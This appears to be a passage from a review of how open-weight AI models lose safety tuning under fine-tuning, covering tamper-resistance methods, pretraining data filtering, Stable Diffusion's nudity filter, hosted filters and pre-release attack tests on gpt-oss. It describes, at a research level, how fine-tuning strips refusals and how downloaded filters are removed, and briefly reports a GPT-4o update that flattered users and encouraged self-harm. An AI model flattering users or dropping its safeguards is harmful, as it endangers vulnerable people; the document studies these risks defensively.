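This favours a model that stays safe for 400 steps over one that fails after 50, even if both end up in the same state. TAR came last of 11 models, with a score of 0.145 in the main table and 0.161 in the text. Its safety score, the share of biosecurity questions it got wrong, averaged 0.917, so it answered only about 8 per cent correctly, when guessing would normally give 25. Its capability score, 0.144, was also below chance, so the model was probably failing to give usable answers. The top-ranked model, Microsoft's small Phi-3, had no special defence, which suggests that the ranking mostly reflects general ability.

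None of these comparisons included SEAM, but *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026) re-evaluated both SEAM and TAR and found that simple attacks still worked against them.

### Whether a model can resist only harmful learning

An ideal safeguard would stop a model from learning harmful tasks and leave it free to learn everything else. This is difficult if harmful and useful updates share directions in the weights, as Ponkshe and colleagues' evidence suggests. Suppose the harmful gradient is (3, 1), where the first direction also serves ordinary learning and the second serves only harm. The speed of harmful learning is proportional to 3² + 1² = 10. Blocking the second direction reduces this to 9, which slows harmful learning by only 10%. Blocking the first reduces it to 1, but also makes a harmless task with gradient (3, 0) impossible to learn.

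It is unclear how closely real models resemble this example. Wang and colleagues plotted harmful and harmless gradients from one matrix in the middle of an undefended model and found the two kinds inseparable, which they suggest partly explains why harmless data can damage safety. But they left out the direction in which the gradients varied most, because the two kinds clearly differed along it. A selective safeguard may therefore be more feasible than the plot suggests.

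Safeguards can hinder harmful fine-tuning while still allowing some harmless fine-tuning. In their developers' tests, models protected with RepNoise and SEAM resisted harmful fine-tuning but learned harmless tasks normally, and models protected with ResAlign learned new dogs and drawing styles. The later failures of RepNoise and SEAM show that this resistance can depend on how an attacker trains the model. SEAM's gradients, for instance, are opposed at the released weights, but nothing guarantees that they stay opposed as fine-tuning changes those weights.

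A model that remains good at learning probably can't be made completely resistant. Li and colleagues argue that an opponent can always treat an erased ability as a new task, and image models can learn new subjects from a few pictures. Destroying the old knowledge can at best force the opponent to teach it again from the beginning. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reaches the same starting point more directly by filtering the pretraining data. Self-destruction could in principle make relearning even harder, but only if the opponent can't avoid the damage.

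Protecting careless users is a more modest goal, because their data doesn't teach the harmful task. The developer only has to keep ordinary fine-tuning from bringing out harmful abilities the model already has. ResAlign comes closest to this in image models, and it trains against a wide range of simulated customizations. Booster and SEAM simulate harmful training instead. Results for chatbots are correspondingly weaker. CRL gave a moderate benefit, SEAM gave a small one in a single test, and a RepNoise model lost much of its protection after training on harmless examples.

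## Safeguards that do not depend on late fine-tuning

If safety erodes because developers add it last, in weights that users then change, developers can either keep the model from learning the harmful ability or put the safeguard somewhere users' training doesn't reach. Both remedies also test the explanation. For example, harmless fine-tuning should not be able to bring back an ability the model never learned.

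### Leaving hazardous biology out of pretraining

*Deep Ignorance* tests the first remedy by removing text related to biological threats from the training data, then pretraining language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. It uses published facts about virology and related subjects as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

The filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list. This removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final stage. In a looser version, a trained classifier checked the documents flagged in the final stage and restored about half of them. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

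The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining withstood. This is still a small attack, equal to about 0.06 per cent of the pretraining, and it took about 17 hours on two processors. The paper suggests that good training data may be harder for an attacker to get than computing power.

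Harmless fine-tuning tests the explanation more directly. Training on Wikipedia text did not change how much the filtered models knew about the hazardous subject, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. This is what we would expect from the second premise if circuit breaking only suppresses the knowledge and filtering keeps the model from acquiring it.

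The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. But they stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50 per cent on a multiple-choice test of the hazardous subject, so their models were fairly weak. A stronger model might lose some ability, for instance in advanced biology.

Filtering also failed when the missing facts were in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination of them held up when the models were both fine-tuned and given the text. This weakness matters more for models that can search the web. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that human experts search better than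 novices, so a model without the filtered knowledge might also be worse at finding the right source. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

### Whether timing matters

Filtering whole documents discards useful text and misses hazardous sentences in otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens from the training data, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth of the computation. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

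Filtering looks more or less durable depending on the measure. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the most medical 20 per cent of their pretraining text, then counted how many tokens of medical articles a model needed before it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model. A model with about a billion weights needed only 100,000 tokens, far fewer than the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The results probably don't conflict, since predicting the next word of a medical article depends a good deal on vocabulary and style, which a model can pick up quickly, while answering a question about virology requires a particular fact.

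Glarou and Jaggi also tried suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table shows how many million medical tokens each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one.

| Method | 113 million weights | 1,030 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 | 0.10 |
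| Filtering tokens | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning with RMU | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 0.39 | 2.09 |

Timing may explain only part of the gap between the last two rows. RMU used as much medical text as the suppression steps did, but all of it after pretraining, and it also works differently from them. An earlier start also doesn't in itself make a safeguard more durable. In another of their experiments, suppression that started 60 per cent of the way through pretraining held up better than suppression that started at the beginning, although in larger models the early start did less damage to other abilities. Perhaps suppression lasts when ordinary training continues between the suppression steps, because anything that ordinary learning easily undoes gets suppressed again.

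Removing only part of the data may achieve very little. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from the pretraining data of gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model, and roughly halved several other biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found that gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. Half of a large collection probably still contains most of the facts.

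### Knowledge and willingness

Filtering can remove a fact because few documents contain it, but a model's willingness to insult someone or help with a fraud doesn't depend on a few particular documents. A model that has learned to answer questions will tend to answer harmful ones too, unless something stops it. *Deep Ignorance* gives this as the reason filtering worked for biology when earlier attempts to filter toxic text had not reliably made models safer. Some of those earlier models were easier to trick after safety tuning than models trained on unfiltered text. Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey, but add that filtering has also failed for some narrow scientific topics.

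Filtering can reduce the harm from lost refusals, though it doesn't prevent the loss. Suppose customization raises the chance that a model complies with a dangerous request from 2 to 30 per cent, and the model gives real help only if it both complies and answers correctly. If it can answer correctly 80 per cent of the time, the chance of real help rises from 1.6 to 24 per cent. If filtering has cut that accuracy to 5 per cent, the same rise in compliance raises the chance of real help only from 0.1 to 1.5 per cent.

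This helps only with tasks that need rare knowledge, and many requests in standard safety tests, such as those for insults or scam messages, don't need it.

Filtering tokens about a subject out of a model's training data can make it easier to teach the model to refuse questions about that subject. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. The token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that a token-filtered model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This distinction wouldn't work for toxicity, because toxic text consists mostly of words the model has seen in innocent contexts.

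### Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on web images that included pornography. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, it used an automatic filter to remove adult images. The filter reduced nudity but did not eliminate it. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) reports that version 2.1 still produced some explicit material when prompts contained sexual words, though less than version 1.5. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), the paper that introduced ESD, and *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) also report nudity from the filtered versions.

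Users can fine-tune a model on the material filtered out of its training data. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) counted customized models on Civitai, a website for sharing them, to see how often users had done this. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Version | Models tagged explicit | Ratio of explicit to other models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
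| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 76,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 28,000 |

Kamachee and colleagues see a strong association between filtering and reduced explicit use, but say that the architecture or users' preferences may have contributed. The last column suggests that preferences mattered a lot. Version 1 had about 200 times as many explicit models as version 2, but it also had about 80 times as many other models, so the ratio of explicit to other models was only about 2.5 times lower for version 2. The filter may have caused some of version 2's unpopularity, since users complained that it couldn't produce explicit pictures, but they also complained about how it handled celebrities and artists' styles.

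SDXL came out in July 2023, and Stability AI did not disclose how it had filtered the training data. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* found that SDXL, as released, was safer than earlier versions. But it has the highest ratio of explicit customized models in the table, so testing only the released model would have been a poor guide to what people later made with it.

These counts cover models that people deliberately modified to produce explicit images. They don't show whether training a filtered model on cartoons or pet photographs would make it produce more nudity, as it did in models with late erasure. If the filter missed some adult pictures, the model may have learned enough from them for that to happen.

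### Combining harmless parts

Image models can combine things they learned separately. A model trained on pictures of giraffes and pictures of bicycles can draw a giraffe riding a bicycle without having seen one. Removing every example of a forbidden kind of picture from the training data is therefore not enough to stop a model from producing one if its parts remain in the data.

Child-safety organizations recommend removing all images of children from training data that contains adult sexual content, so that a model can't combine the two. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested how well such filtering works, using pictures of children wearing glasses as a harmless substitute.

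The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94 per cent of the children, which would leave millions of pictures of children in a web-scale dataset. Filtering gave limited protection against people who could only write prompts. It gave none against people who could fine-tune the model, because fine-tuning restored the filtered concept even after perfect filtering. Filtering also had side effects, such as making it harder to generate pictures of playgrounds.

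Language models may also develop dangerous abilities by combining harmless pieces of text that a filter has approved, though Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. A working procedure usually depends on exact details, which are harder to work out from general knowledge than a picture is to compose from familiar objects.

### Filters on hosted services and in downloads

The second remedy leaves the model's abilities alone and checks its inputs and outputs. On a hosted service, customers can send examples for fine-tuning, but every prompt and answer still passes through the provider's filter, which fine-tuning doesn't change.

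However, the filter has more to catch after customization, because hosting does not preserve the model's own refusals. Qi and colleagues found this when they customized GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service. Suppose the filter stops nine out of ten harmful answers, and customization raises the share of harmful requests that the model answers from 5 to 30 per cent. The share that get an answer past the filter then rises from 0.5 to 3 per cent.

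People who download a model can leave the filter out. Stability AI supplied one with the first Stable Diffusion, and users could easily turn it off. Supplying a filter may still be worthwhile, because Concordia AI and Z.AI (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that such filters help prevent accidental misuse. Someone who trains a chatbot to talk like a ship's captain has no reason to remove the filter, and it could catch some of the harmful answers that the style training lets through. But if that person shares only the customized weights, the next user may not get the filter. Fine-tuning the filter can also break it, as the experiment with Granite Guardian suggests.

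A provider that hosts its model can also withdraw it. In April 2025, OpenAI reverted an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluation found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do this with the larger gpt-oss model, which Casper and colleagues say people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

Hosting protects people only if the provider uses this control. In late December 2025, people used the image-editing feature of Grok, xAI's hosted model, to make sexualized pictures of others without their consent. Kamachee and colleagues cite a peak of 7,751 sexualized images an hour.

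### What open weights make possible

Moving all customization to hosted services would have drawbacks. A hospital may be unable to send patient records to another company's computers, and some users have no reliable internet connection. Open weights let people adapt a model to languages and professions that large developers neglect, as in the study of refusals in Hausa. Open weights also make it easier for new firms to compete and give more people a say in how AI develops.

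Safety research depends on open weights too. Most experiments on safety erosion used models such as Llama, Qwen and Stable Diffusion. With only a hosted service, Kim and colleagues could not have subtracted a customization from the original weights, and Guo and colleagues could not have swapped internal states between two models.

Concordia AI and Z.AI cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that these benefits may outweigh the added risk of releasing weights. Z.AI develops open-weight models, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But the risk a release adds depends on what people can already get elsewhere, so a model that only matches existing open ones adds little risk.

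### Tests before release

A developer who can't recall a released model has to consider what others could turn it into. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore argues that testing should cover the changes a malicious user could feasibly make. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

Wallace and colleagues, who ran these tests, assumed an attacker with technical expertise and more than a million dollars' worth of computing time. Further training reduced refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly zero while preserving general ability. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the resulting model scored one point higher than o3, one of the company's closed models, on one test and did worse on the rest. In external biology tests, the two scored about the same. In simulated attacks on computer networks,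 the model succeeded only with hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" capability, the level at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models and found that it generally matched or slightly exceeded them in biology. They did not fine-tune the other models, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what those models could already do. But they may have underestimated what an attacker could do, because their training data was limited and they didn't try further pretraining on the documents that had been filtered out. OpenAI also wanted to release the model, and its own staff ran most of the tests and judged the results.

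Few developers have published anything comparable. In early 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model with reported pre-release tests against fine-tuning attacks. Kamachee and colleagues found no mention of such tests in the technical reports for ten popular open-weight video models.

Concordia AI and Z.AI call worst-case fine-tuning tests a necessary step and divide models into three zones. A developer can release a green-zone model if its risk is broadly acceptable even after others have modified it. A yellow-zone model needs a restricted or gradual release, and a red-zone model should not be released. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 gradually in 2026, first to vetted security partners, then more widely as a hosted service, and finally as downloadable weights. Trial stages can reveal problems while the developer still controls the model, but the developer loses that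 control when the weights become public.

Wallace and colleagues also warn that if developers compare each release only with existing models, a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one adds little to the last. Developers therefore need an absolute limit as well.

Worst-case tests give little information about benign customization. They estimate how much harm a skilled attacker could do with a model, and a model can pass because it lacks the knowledge to be very dangerous. That model might lose most of its refusals after training on a hundred everyday instructions. Concordia AI and Z.AI list this accidental loss among the risks of open release. A developer could measure it by fine-tuning the model on a few ordinary datasets and publishing its refusal rates before and after. This would cost far less than simulating an attacker with a million-dollar budget, and customizers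 would learn how much safety they are likely to lose.
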